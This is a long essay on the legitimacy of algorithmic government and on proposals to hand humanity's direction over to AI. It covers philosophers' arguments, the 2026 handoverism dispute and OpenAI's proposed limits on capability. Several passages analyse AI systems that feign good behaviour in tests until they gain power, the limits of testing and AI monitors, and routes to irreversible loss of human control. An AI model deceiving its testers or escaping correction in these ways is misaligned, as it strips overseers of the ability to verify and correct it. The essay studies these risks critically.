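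1. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a novel might sit beside a saucepan. The system wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers know its purpose and roughly how it works, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that public institutions could end up in the same position after a series of sensible upgrades.

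He argues that citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, because a state that can force them to obey should treat them as moral equals. Knowing only what the system does isn't enough, though they don't need to understand every line of its code.

### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Danaher's first premise could demand a lot or very little, depending on what counts as taking part. Most claimants today only fill in a form, and few citizens have helped write a benefit rule. If legitimacy requires more than that, almost no modern state has it. But if voting for the legislature is enough, a machine could apply the legislature's rules without reducing anyone's participation.

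Human officials can also be hard to understand. A refusal letter may cite a regulation when the official actually refused out of tiredness or dislike of the claimant's tone. A tester can rerun software with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, but nobody can do this with an official. Danaher replies that people's present dependence on experts is a compromise they should overcome if they can, and he expects data-mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks present bureaucracy is ideal, but a government choosing between officials and software, both imperfect, needs to know which one's decisions are harder to challenge.

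Written reasons can be valuable even when they don't describe how an official actually reached a decision. Once an office has written that nursing a parent is not good cause, a court can reject that reading of the law, and the next claimant can demand the same treatment. A language model can write such reasons too. Caputo expects AI to explain refusals of welfare benefits to each applicant individually, which challenges Danaher's second premise. The explanation might not match how the decision was made, but a court could still hold the agency to it.

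Danaher gives three reasons why it would be hard to make systems understandable. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, learning systems make rules that no programmer wrote, and new software is usually built on older software written by many other teams. A government could deal with secrecy by refusing to buy any algorithm it isn't allowed to disclose. The other two obstacles are harder to remove, and Danaher thinks making a learning system easier to interpret may make it less useful.

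He doubts that human review would solve the problem. The European Union's 1995 data protection law gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, and its 2018 replacement kept a similar right. But a reviewer can't do much if nobody can follow the system. If only specialists can follow it, courts and citizens must trust the specialists, which brings back the rule of experts that worried Estlund. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not help either. When teams of people and computers played the best chess, top players could be a disadvantage to their team because they overruled the computer too often. Citizens might similarly get the best results by following their assistants' advice.

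Even if all of Danaher's premises are true, they show only that algocracy has a drawback. He accepts that it may also have benefits, including procedural ones. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that some people prefer human officials because the bias favours them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since software can copy its makers' biases, but he thinks it is a reason not to dismantle these systems altogether.

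In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only indirectly, by leading to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties rulers owe the public. Machines don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new explanation of why it is illegitimate, but doesn't claim that it is legitimate.

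For an ordinary benefits office, a fairly simple explanation is that the government already had duties to claimants when it installed the system. If a minister owes them reasons, buying a machine that gives none doesn't remove that duty, just as hiring a clerk who refuses to speak wouldn't. Volkov's point would be much harder to answer if no human authority were responsible for the machine.

### The case for the box

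In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it does this. The box is like the perfect benefits office, but with power over policy as well as individual claims.

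Sætra thinks such a society should use the box. He argues that the first purpose of politics is to settle a society's basic values, and that the society should then adopt whichever policies serve them best. If AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas, it should have the power to do so there, while people still choose the goals. He calls his defence shallow because it leaves out problems such as bias, privacy and liberty. He also didn't think the AI of 2020 could do the job.

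Sætra considers five objections, two of which concern participation. One, based on a reading of Aristotle, is that humans need politics to live fully. The other is that a government is legitimate only if its citizens take part in it. He answers that few people take part now, and that more might do so if politics were about basic values instead of technical detail. Citizens could also help design the algorithms, as people did in a project that built software to allocate food donations.

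Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that a machine incapable of morality also cannot be corrupted, although the people who give it goals can be.

Sætra replies to the objection that nobody could understand the AI by saying that politicians don't understand their experts' methods either, and can judge both the experts and the AI by results. He would call it an improvement if government became more efficient and nothing else got worse, but Danaher claims that something else does get worse. Sætra also says AI is transparent as long as nobody hides its methods and inputs, even if people can't follow them. That kind of transparency wouldn't much help the woman in the benefits office, because she could receive a billion numbers and still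 not know why she was refused.

Judging decisions by their results works best when the results come quickly and everyone agrees how to measure them. A change to pensions may take forty years to show its full effects, and nobody will know what another policy would have done. An individual also can't tell from good overall results whether the office treated her properly.

The last objection is that nobody would be responsible. Sætra suggests making the system's producers legally liable, or setting up a human council to supervise it. The council seems better, because a company can pay compensation for a bad policy but voters can't remove it from office.

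Sætra's sharp division between goals and policies is a bigger problem than any of the five. Suppose voters tell the box to reduce child poverty and protect economic growth. One policy lifts 200,000 children out of poverty and costs 1% of national income. Another lifts 100,000 and costs 0.4%. The voters' instructions don't settle which is better, so the box has to decide how much national income to give up for each child lifted out of poverty. Voters could set that figure themselves, but thousands of similar choices would follow. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, which makes it harder to see how the box could decide the technical questions while the public decides the political ones.

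He would accept using AI this way only if people keep democratic control of society's goals, supervise the system for bias and other harm, and have a working backup in case it fails or they want to use it less. He notes that many learning systems trained on normal behaviour had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic. He also warns that real AI, unlike a box that nobody built, comes from companies that seek profit. A government that met these conditions would be delegating decisions, since people could take them back.

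### Who may hold the power

Being good at making a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a wise investor whose friend spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but isn't entitled to take it over. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore criticise writers who treat accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency as the source of a system's legitimacy, because describing how well someone uses power doesn't explain why that person should have it.

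In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) judges power over other people by what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. Good aims are not enough, because even power that does good can limit people's freedom, put some people above others, and let a few set the terms on which everyone lives. A large enough benefit might outweigh these objections, but only proper procedures and a proper holder can fully answer them.

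Lazar's example is the contact-tracing apps that governments wanted during the pandemic. The apps worked well only with a system from Apple and Google, and the companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support human contact tracers. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that democratic health authorities should have made the choice.

The perfect benefits office passes the test of aims, and it may pass the test of who holds power if an elected legislature set it up, but it fails the test of procedure. Lazar thinks that people subject to such power should be able to understand why a decision was made and contest it, and that those who repeatedly misuse the power should face dismissal. Anyone who governs others must therefore give them reasons, though Lazar doesn't hold every use of AI to equally strict standards. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024),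 he argues that people need not abolish government by algorithm, because it can be legitimate if it meets all three tests.

It is harder to say what makes someone a proper holder. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three answers. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. A woman who needs money for rent can't take her claim to another benefits office, so her agreement is hardly voluntary. People with the least money usually have the fewest alternatives and the most at stake, so their consent is the weakest.

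Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires a government to justify its basic rules in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. This may settle whether people should have equal votes or free speech, but it probably won't settle how many harmless defendants a court may jail to prevent one crime, because reasonable people disagree about such questions.

Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. Voters wouldn't need to inspect code. Parliaments already authorise companies to sell insurance and forbid them to discriminate, without setting each customer's premium. But influence is never equal, since some citizens have far more money and time than others. The more equal it is, the more legitimacy democratic authorisation gives a system. Stone and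 Mittelstadt expect different answers to suit different systems, and don't claim to have settled the matter.

An existing agency may need fresh authority when it automates. It keeps its right to decide claims when it starts using software, but if a contractor's engineers decide what the software counts as "good cause", they gain a power over claimants that nobody gave them. The legislature could restore control by writing the definition itself or by requiring the agency to approve and publish it.

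*Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, discusses a test from Pettit, who thinks a government is legitimate when people can regard an unwelcome decision as just tough luck. The woman could see her refusal that way if she had an equal say in the law and could check that the office had applied it to her as it does to everyone else. If the office gives her no reasons, she has to take its word that nobody singled her out.

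### What people want from democracy

Machine government may be more popular than these arguments suggest. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and over 75% in China. But the public can be wrong about who deserves power, so popularity doesn't establish legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until people learned what they had done.

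Lechterman compares four proposals for using AI in politics and shows that each assumes something different about why democracy is valuable.

| Proposal | What it assumes about democracy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI candidates stand for election | Representation is sound, but human politicians get tired, lie and take bribes | The job includes negotiating, judging and managing people |
| Every citizen has a bot that negotiates laws with other citizens' bots | Direct democracy is best, and representatives exist only because countries are large | It loses politicians' skills and may favour citizens with more time and education |
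| A system works out what people want from their purchases, travel and searches | Government should satisfy everyone's preferences fairly | What people click on may not be what they value |
| One system governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good | Government exists to produce good results | People no longer govern themselves |

Chatbots stood or prepared to stand for office in Russia and New Zealand around 2018, and Lechterman is surely right that they couldn't have done the work. That practical objection is weakening as AI agents improve. His objection to the second and third proposals doesn't depend on the technology. People often change their minds when they have to defend a view in public, and a system that only collects their existing preferences leaves that out. Alnemr similarly argues in *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* that government by algorithm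 reduces the role of people's voices in politics and their chances to take part in civic life.

The fourth proposal is the hardest for defenders of democracy to reject. Some of them value democracy because democracies tend to be peaceful, prosperous and respectful of rights. Lechterman argues that if a machine reliably did better on all three, these defenders would have to accept a moral obligation to put it in charge.

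Others value democracy because giving some citizens more power than others treats those citizens as superior. Lechterman thinks this defence may fail too, because a machine wouldn't live among people as a privileged class. The defence still partly applies if a few people can instruct the machine. Removing human control would avoid that inequality, but then nobody could correct the machine.

A remaining argument is that people should be able to see their society as partly their own work. Laws made by a machine might serve them perfectly and still feel like someone else's. Lechterman admits that nobody knows how much weight this deserves, and that many people might give up this sense of authorship for a large reduction in injustice. A refugee with no vote in any country might do so at once. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra thinks that people who value human involvement in politics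 may need stronger arguments for it.

### Rules, discretion and values

Whether a machine may make a public decision also depends on how much the law has already settled. Suppose a claimant must have worked for 20 weeks to get unemployment benefits and the records show 14. The legislature has made the important choice, and the office only has to apply it. Officials have to use more discretion when they decide whether someone had "good cause" to quit. Some public decisions leave even more open because they require a choice between values, such as privacy and security.

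The perfect benefits office is less puzzling when the rule is settled. Even if the machine can't explain its decision, a clerk can look up the file and tell the claimant that she worked 14 weeks and needed 20. If no clerk can find such a reason, it is hard to see how anyone could know the machine was applying the rule. So the office has little excuse for refusing to give reasons in these cases.

Caputo thinks AI is best suited to this kind of work. Courts see only the few cases that people appeal, but an agency can audit a sample of all its decisions. If the agency publishes its rules, gives reasons for each decision and offers people a real chance to contest the facts, there seems to be no strong objection in principle to letting a machine decide, and the practical question is whether it gets enough cases right.

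Discretion is harder, because software that treats every case alike can turn a flexible standard into a fixed rule. If it always refuses people who quit their jobs to care for a parent, it has in effect added a rule to the law. That might be better than letting the answer depend on which official handles the case. But someone with authority should adopt the rule openly, and officials should be able to depart from it in unusual cases.

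Caputo's middle category is technical rulemaking, where agencies must combine science, economics and policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. AI could help people outside the agency find the assumptions that mattered, but Caputo doesn't want it to replace expert judgement. He also proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and that courts give more weight to decisions by agencies that have audited their systems properly. An audit is less useful for discretionary decisions, because experts may disagree about which answers were right.

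The greatest danger lies in choices between values, because people may present a moral choice as a neutral calculation. Caputo calls this "values laundering". Suppose a regulator asks an AI system whether to approve a drug now or wait for another trial. Early approval would save 300 people who would otherwise die waiting, but side effects would kill 100 others. If all deaths count equally, the regulator should approve the drug. But if a death from an approved drug counts four times as much as a death from delay, the comparison is 400 to 300 and the regulator should wait. A report that recommends waiting might give both death tolls correctly without mentioning that it weighted them differently.

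Human experts can hide choices in the same way, and Caputo notes that scholars have criticised scientific advice for this. AI could reduce the problem if it showed what each weight implied and who would gain or lose. Caputo wants it to do that and leave the decision to democratic institutions, although he warns that how it frames a choice could also manipulate people. An instrumentalist might let a wise enough machine decide, but those who think legitimacy comes from democratic authorisation can't, because being wise doesn't mean the machine has been authorised.

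Decisions that look like simple rule-following can also involve moral choices. Robodebt's averaging looked like arithmetic, but the government had decided that claimants must prove they owed nothing. Before automating a decision, an agency should therefore ask who would be worse off if the rule were read differently, and whether anyone with authority has chosen between the readings.

### Officials who can say no

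Even a machine that is accurate, gives reasons and has a legislature's approval could remove a safeguard. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that liberal democracy depends on officials who challenge their superiors, demand justifications and delay orders they think wrong. This friction is often frustrating, but it makes it harder for anyone to use the state for tyranny.

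Livermore would keep the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions in which people still argue and resist. He uses "algoarchy" for cases where that resistance has gone. Having a person approve each decision isn't enough to prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers who click a button all day have nobody to argue with and little chance of stopping anything.

He applies this to Albania's AI minister, which is to choose the suppliers for more than a billion dollars of government contracts a year. He thinks the plan may be defensible given the country's corruption. But he points out that contracts can also help new communities gain a place in politics, and that local officials can use them to build alliances against the party in power. A system designed to stop an official from hiring her cousin might also prevent these political uses of contracts.

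Resistance by officials protects bad policies as well as good ones. Officials in the American South spent years obstructing court orders to desegregate schools, and to a hungry claimant, a benefits clerk who works slowly out of conscience looks much the same as a lazy one. Livermore accepts that some government functions can do without human resistance. The case for keeping it seems strongest in policing, prisons and the army, where officials use force and may do irreversible harm. It is much weaker in an office that checks whether somebody worked for 20 weeks.

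Governments could try to design software that refuses unlawful orders, or that needs approval from several independent agencies before taking a drastic step. Independent approval is safer, because a single update can change what every copy of a program will refuse.

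## Should humanity hand its direction over to AI?

Besides losing power by accident or in a coup, people could deliberately hand it over to AI. The fullest defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, an essay Scott Alexander published in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, a view that almost everyone in AI safety rejects. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

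This hope appeared before the essay in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity and people live well under their care. Parekh reports that Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of an AI future, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei once said the Culture came closest to depicting a good one.

Nobody knows how many people in the field want a handover. After a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies holds some version of this view, along with a higher share of people in core jobs inside them. Her estimate seems to include people who are merely resigned to a handover. One engineer at a large AI company told her that it was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better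 than everyone dying.

### Five versions, from guardian to god

Alexander calls his five versions Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names refer to familiar political ideas, so a reader can roughly tell how much power people would keep.

Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed several elected governments. A Kemalist AI would guard a constitution in a similar way. People would still elect governments, set taxes and run schools, but the AI would make the final decisions about what the constitution allows.

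President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI, suggests a machine at the head of the executive. If the job resembled a human presidency, a legislature would still make the laws and control the budget. Voters would be handing over the executive for good unless they could dismiss the machine every four years, in which case they would only be delegating.

A Parliament of Angels suggests many well-meaning AIs making decisions together. People might keep some influence over which AIs sit in it or whose interests each one represents, but they would not be members themselves. The AIs could catch one another's mistakes as long as they were not all copies of the same system.

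Political philosophers call a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud a "night-watchman state". An AI confined to that role would leave people to decide almost everything else, though they could never overpower it.

In the last version, people tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" and keep only what it chooses to leave them. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, provided people have first determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Alexander doesn't propose giving this instruction to any existing system.

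Whether people can change the arrangement when they and the AI disagree is a better measure of how much they have handed over than the number of decisions they still make. For example, people might make far more decisions for themselves under a Night Watchman than under President Claude, yet find the Night Watchman much harder to remove.

Teslo found it hard to get a concrete description of how a handover to AI would work. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety, the most concrete account. The God version is especially vague. "Our own satisfaction" could mean that of eight billion people or of the few dozen employees who ran the tests.

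### The argument for handing over

The case for a handover can be set out in five premises:

1. A state exists to provide services, such as safety, justice and help for people in need.
2. People may let a machine provide any service that it provides better than they do.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will provide all of these services better than people do.
4. People can verify that the AI means well.
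5. The alternatives are worse than a handover, or would not last.

If all five are true, people should hand control to AI. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports a shorter version of the argument, that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Like Danaher, supporters compare this to driving, which they say people should do much less once self-driving cars are safer.

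The comparison supports automating particular services, but a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Even if the car drove more safely than any human, that would not justify programming it to take her to the gym instead of the pub, even if the gym were better for her. Anyone making the argument needs to show that choosing society's destination is a service like steering.

That makes the third premise harder to defend, too. Superintelligence would plausibly forecast floods, catch murderers and manage hospitals better than people. But whether a rich country should have shorter working weeks or faster growth depends partly on what its people want. If an AI asked them and did as they said, they would still be choosing the direction, and they would need something like politics to work out their answer. If it decided for them, its skill at managing hospitals would be little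 evidence that it had chosen well.

### Verifying a ruler wiser than its judges

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI is benevolent. Sætra would judge a policy-making AI by its results, but the results of a handover might take decades to appear, and people would disagree about whether they were good. Engineers can observe self-driving cars on millions of trips, but a handover of the whole world would happen only once. An AI might also behave well at first in order to be trusted with more power later, which self-driving cars don't do.

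Even for honest mistakes, testing establishes less than one might think. If a system makes *n* independent decisions without a serious error, the highest error rate *q* that is still consistent with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Three thousand flawless decisions can't rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. An AI ruler that made a thousand major decisions a year might still make one serious error a year. People could live with that if they could correct the errors, as they do with human governments, but after a permanent handover only the AI could correct them.

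Deception is a harder problem, because an AI that wanted power and understood the tests would behave well until it had power. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 60 mean well, 30 have bad aims and show them when tested, and 10 have bad aims and hide them. A test that catches 27 of the 30 that show bad aims lets 73 systems through, of which 60, or 82%, mean well. A perfect test of behaviour would catch all 30 and raise this share to 60 out of 70, or 86%, which is the limit for this kind of testing. If only one system hid its bad aims and 39 showed theirs, the limit would be 98%. Nobody knows the real proportion of deceptive systems, and behaviour in tests can't reveal it, since they behave just like the good ones.

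Researchers might get past this limit by examining how a system works inside. But even if the AI deceived no one, the judges would still know less than the ruler. If it ordered every port in the country to close for a year, for reasons too complicated for any expert to follow, the judges couldn't tell whether it had foreseen a disaster or cared less about sailors and dockworkers than people do. They could approve only the orders they understand, but they would then lose much of the benefit of having a wiser ruler. Approving the others would mean trusting the AI, so they would need to have verified beforehand that it deserves that trust.

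Defenders of handover reasonably reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can check a proof she would never have thought of, and a patient can tell that his fever has gone. An AI could build trust over many years through cures that work, forecasts that come true and arguments that survive criticism. This would be real evidence of its competence and some evidence of its good intentions.

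An AI's record of correct proofs would be weaker evidence about how it would govern than about its mathematical ability. Everyone accepts the same rules for checking a proof, but people have no such rules for judging the best direction for a civilisation. Their judgement may also change while the AI governs. If 95% of people approved of an AI after it had governed for thirty years, that could be because it had governed well or because it had taught two generations to like how it governed.

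People could also use AI to check AI. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control. AI monitors would help aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the present course and that people would quickly lose control. The proposal would need a cap on how fast AI progresses, and he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

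The monitors need checking as well. If people trust each generation of AI to approve the next, and each approval has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. This matters for a handover because a ruling AI would presumably improve or replace itself. People might correctly judge the system they put in charge but know nothing about the one in charge decades later.

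The harder it is to remove a ruler, the more certain people need to be beforehand. Nobody verifies human rulers, and voters know little about what a candidate really wants and are often wrong. But they don't need to be sure about a mayor, because she has limited powers, other officials can stop her, and they can vote her out. For a President Claude that faced real elections, a good record and reasonable precautions might be enough. For the God version, people would need to be nearly certain, and no existing method could make them so.

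### Is self-government only a service?

Teslo thinks government is more than a service like roof repair, where most people don't mind who does the work as long as the roof stops leaking. If government is only that, insisting on human rule is like insisting on a bad roofer. But even in the happiest versions of a handover to AI, she writes, people become the comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and she can't see what democracy would mean there.

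Independence movements suggest that she is right about what many people value. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American rule, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He thought Filipinos were entitled to govern themselves even if they did it badly, so evidence that Americans governed better would not have addressed his claim.

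A defender of handover could say that Quezon was objecting to rule by other people. Americans ruled the Philippines partly for their own benefit and regarded themselves as superior, while an aligned AI would do neither. The defender could add that millions of people have moved to well-run countries where they can't vote, so they are evidently willing to give up a say in government for good services. But most of those migrants can go home, and they are usually still citizens of another country. If the whole world were handed over to AI, people would have nowhere else to go.

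Some activities also lose their point when someone else does them. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a friend who asks Claude to find the fastest computer-assisted way through the game Pokémon Blue, which he had never tried to do himself. After a couple of days of prompts he has a new world record, but it is hardly his achievement. The same would be true of government if people value seeing their laws as partly their own work, as in the argument about authorship that Lechterman discusses.

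Teslo adds, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that technology's stated goal is now, for the first time, to reduce people's power to act. Silicon Valley's founding story was that computers would increase it. Handoverists could answer that people might have more freedom in daily life, since a wise ruler would have little reason to censor their books or regulate their marriages. But the AI could take this freedom away at will, which Pettit would call domination.

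A vote in favour of handover would meet part of the objection, because people would then have chosen their ruler, but it would not settle what they may choose on behalf of others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A permanent handover goes further, because it also binds people who aren't born yet. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can amend them. An AI that let them amend the handover whenever they liked would escape Mill's objection, but that arrangement would be delegation rather than handover.

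This means that defenders of handover have to show not only that an AI would provide better services, but that the improvement is worth what people would lose. Self-government still might not outweigh everything else. A parent whose child would die under human rule but live under the AI's might choose the AI without hesitation.

### Would anything else last?

Mowshowitz opposes handing humanity's direction over to AI, but he makes the best argument for it. He has looked for a plan that lets people build superintelligence and keep control of their future, and every one he knows of either involves something worse than a handover or is so unstable that it would fall apart. The only alternative he sees is not to build superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have nothing better to offer and talk vaguely about doing something democratic.

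The instability comes mostly from competition. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes under the name roon, as saying that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that embracing the coming machine world has been the best predictor of any organisation's success for decades. Roon writes that organisations end up giving more of themselves to bringing that world about, whatever their original goals. If roon is right, a country that keeps its human ministers can expect to fall behind one that replaces them with AI.

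Parekh prefers a world in which billions of AIs work for eight billion people and none of them rules. Dickens explains why this wouldn't happen by itself. The most powerful person alive today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, and that rough balance limits how much harm coups and dictators can do. Superintelligence could destroy that balance, so people would have to build a new one deliberately and gradually. Even billions of separate assistants could end up running society without anyone having chosen them to, if they bargained with one another too fast for their owners to follow.

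In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that wanting people to stay in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. If the limits held, nobody would have to judge a ruler vastly wiser than themselves. The proposal is therefore a milder version of not building superintelligence, and it depends just as much on rivals keeping to the agreement.

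In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls OpenAI's post excellent but insists that saying handover is not the plan "is not a plan". He thinks that if nobody can describe a good future even with an aligned superintelligence, it would be close to insane to keep trying to build one.

Someone who accepts that the alternatives are unstable can conclude that people should carefully hand control to an AI they have chosen and tested, before competition forces them to do it badly. But they can also conclude that people should stop. The instability argument supports handing over control only if stopping is impossible or would require giving up too much, and the argument doesn't establish that political claim.

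The choice also depends on how much people could learn about the AI by waiting and how dangerous the wait would be, as a rough calculation shows. Let a handover to an AI that means well be worth 1, a handover to one that doesn't be worth 0, and continued human government be worth 0.6. With 86% confidence in the AI, the limit in the earlier example, handing over now is worth 0.86. Suppose that waiting ten years would produce a test that exposes even deceptive systems. People would then hand over if the AI passed and keep governing themselves if it failed, which is worth 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.6, or about 0.94. Waiting is better unless the risk of a catastrophe in those ten years is above about 9%.

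The difference between 0.94 and 0.86 is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It disappears if no better test ever arrives, because waiting would gain nothing. And if self-government matters enough that human rule is worth 0.9, 86% confidence doesn't justify a handover at all. Two people can therefore agree about the machine and still disagree about handing over, because one thinks the next ten years are very dangerous or the other values self-government highly.

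Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, thinks many people in the industry have stopped asking whether a handover would be good. In October he told a Harvard audience that there was a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. He urged his listeners to reject it. He later published the lecture on his company's website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

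If Ball is right, the consensus is poor evidence for a handover. Engineers who share an intuition about the future have not weighed it against other futures, and Teslo points out that being close to a technology doesn't make people much better at predicting its effect on society. The belief could also be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its rivals to hand over control anyway has less reason to hold back. Teslo says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. But some in the field deny that the consensus exists, and Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it.

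### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November, when the news site Axios published the report by Mills. Mills reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to the report, some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority.

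Both statements about Anthropic's staff rest on unnamed sources, whom Mills describes as familiar with internal discussions. The report also cites evidence on the record. A slide disclosed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on principles derived from human values. That year he also said AI systems might one day lead research projects and give human scientists orders. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

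The critics Mills cites had not attacked Anthropic by name. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" mostly means people repeating a line from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He also calls the phrase about surrendering some decision-making power uncharitable, since anyone who lets Claude write code has done that.

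Amodei replied the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that his essays constantly stress the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes handing government over to AI, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. OpenAI's proposal for limits, which appeared five days later, is more than a slogan but is still only a proposal.

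Williams (2026) doesn't believe Amodei's denial. The main reason given in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* is that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also argues that handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good it can and has a lot of influence at Anthropic.

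The evidence about other people is weaker. It may well show that handover has supporters at Anthropic. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, one of its founders, spoke in a 2025 interview of expecting a "handoff". But colleagues can disagree, and Brown may expect a handoff without wanting one. Williams also cites Teslo's figure of 30 to 40% as the share that supports handover, but that figure seems to include people who have only given up hope of avoiding it. Mowshowitz, by contrast, says the denial matches all of Amodei's other public statements that he knows of. The closest he found to a contradiction was the "god in a box" slide from 2023, but he doubts that it had full corporate approval, and the words were not Amodei's.

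Amodei's writing is harder to dismiss. He describes an economy in which AI decides who gets what, without necessarily recommending it. But deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, so an AI that did it would be governing. He may think that voters would set up such a system and could abolish it. If so, his position is consistent, and the important question is whether voters really could abolish it.

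*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes a different criticism, that no democratic process chose to build this technology. Amodei has told interviewers that representative governments might one day help write the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are too slow. He has also said that some joint oversight by democratic governments may be the right direction but would take years. Yet he thinks AI powerful enough to need such oversight could arrive as soon as 2027. Even if his commitment to democracy is sincere, the oversight could come too late to have any effect.

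### When many delegations add up to a handover

Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is sensible, but it is much easier to apply to a single decision than to many. Driving a bus, forecasting demand for buses and drawing up a timetable from the forecast are all tasks. If machines do all three and also write the budget that the timetable requires, the councillors who approve the budget may have no practical way to ask for anything else.

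A series of decisions to hand power to AI can be irreversible as a whole even if each one could be reversed on its own. Suppose AI runs ten of a country's ministries, and the government keeps 2,000 officials in reserve who can manage without it. If each ministry needs 1,000 of them, every minister can truthfully tell parliament that her own ministry could go back to human control, but the country could take back only two at once. If all ten used the same AI and people lost confidence in it, the government would have to leave it in charge of at least eight, even though parliament had never voted to hand over most of the state.

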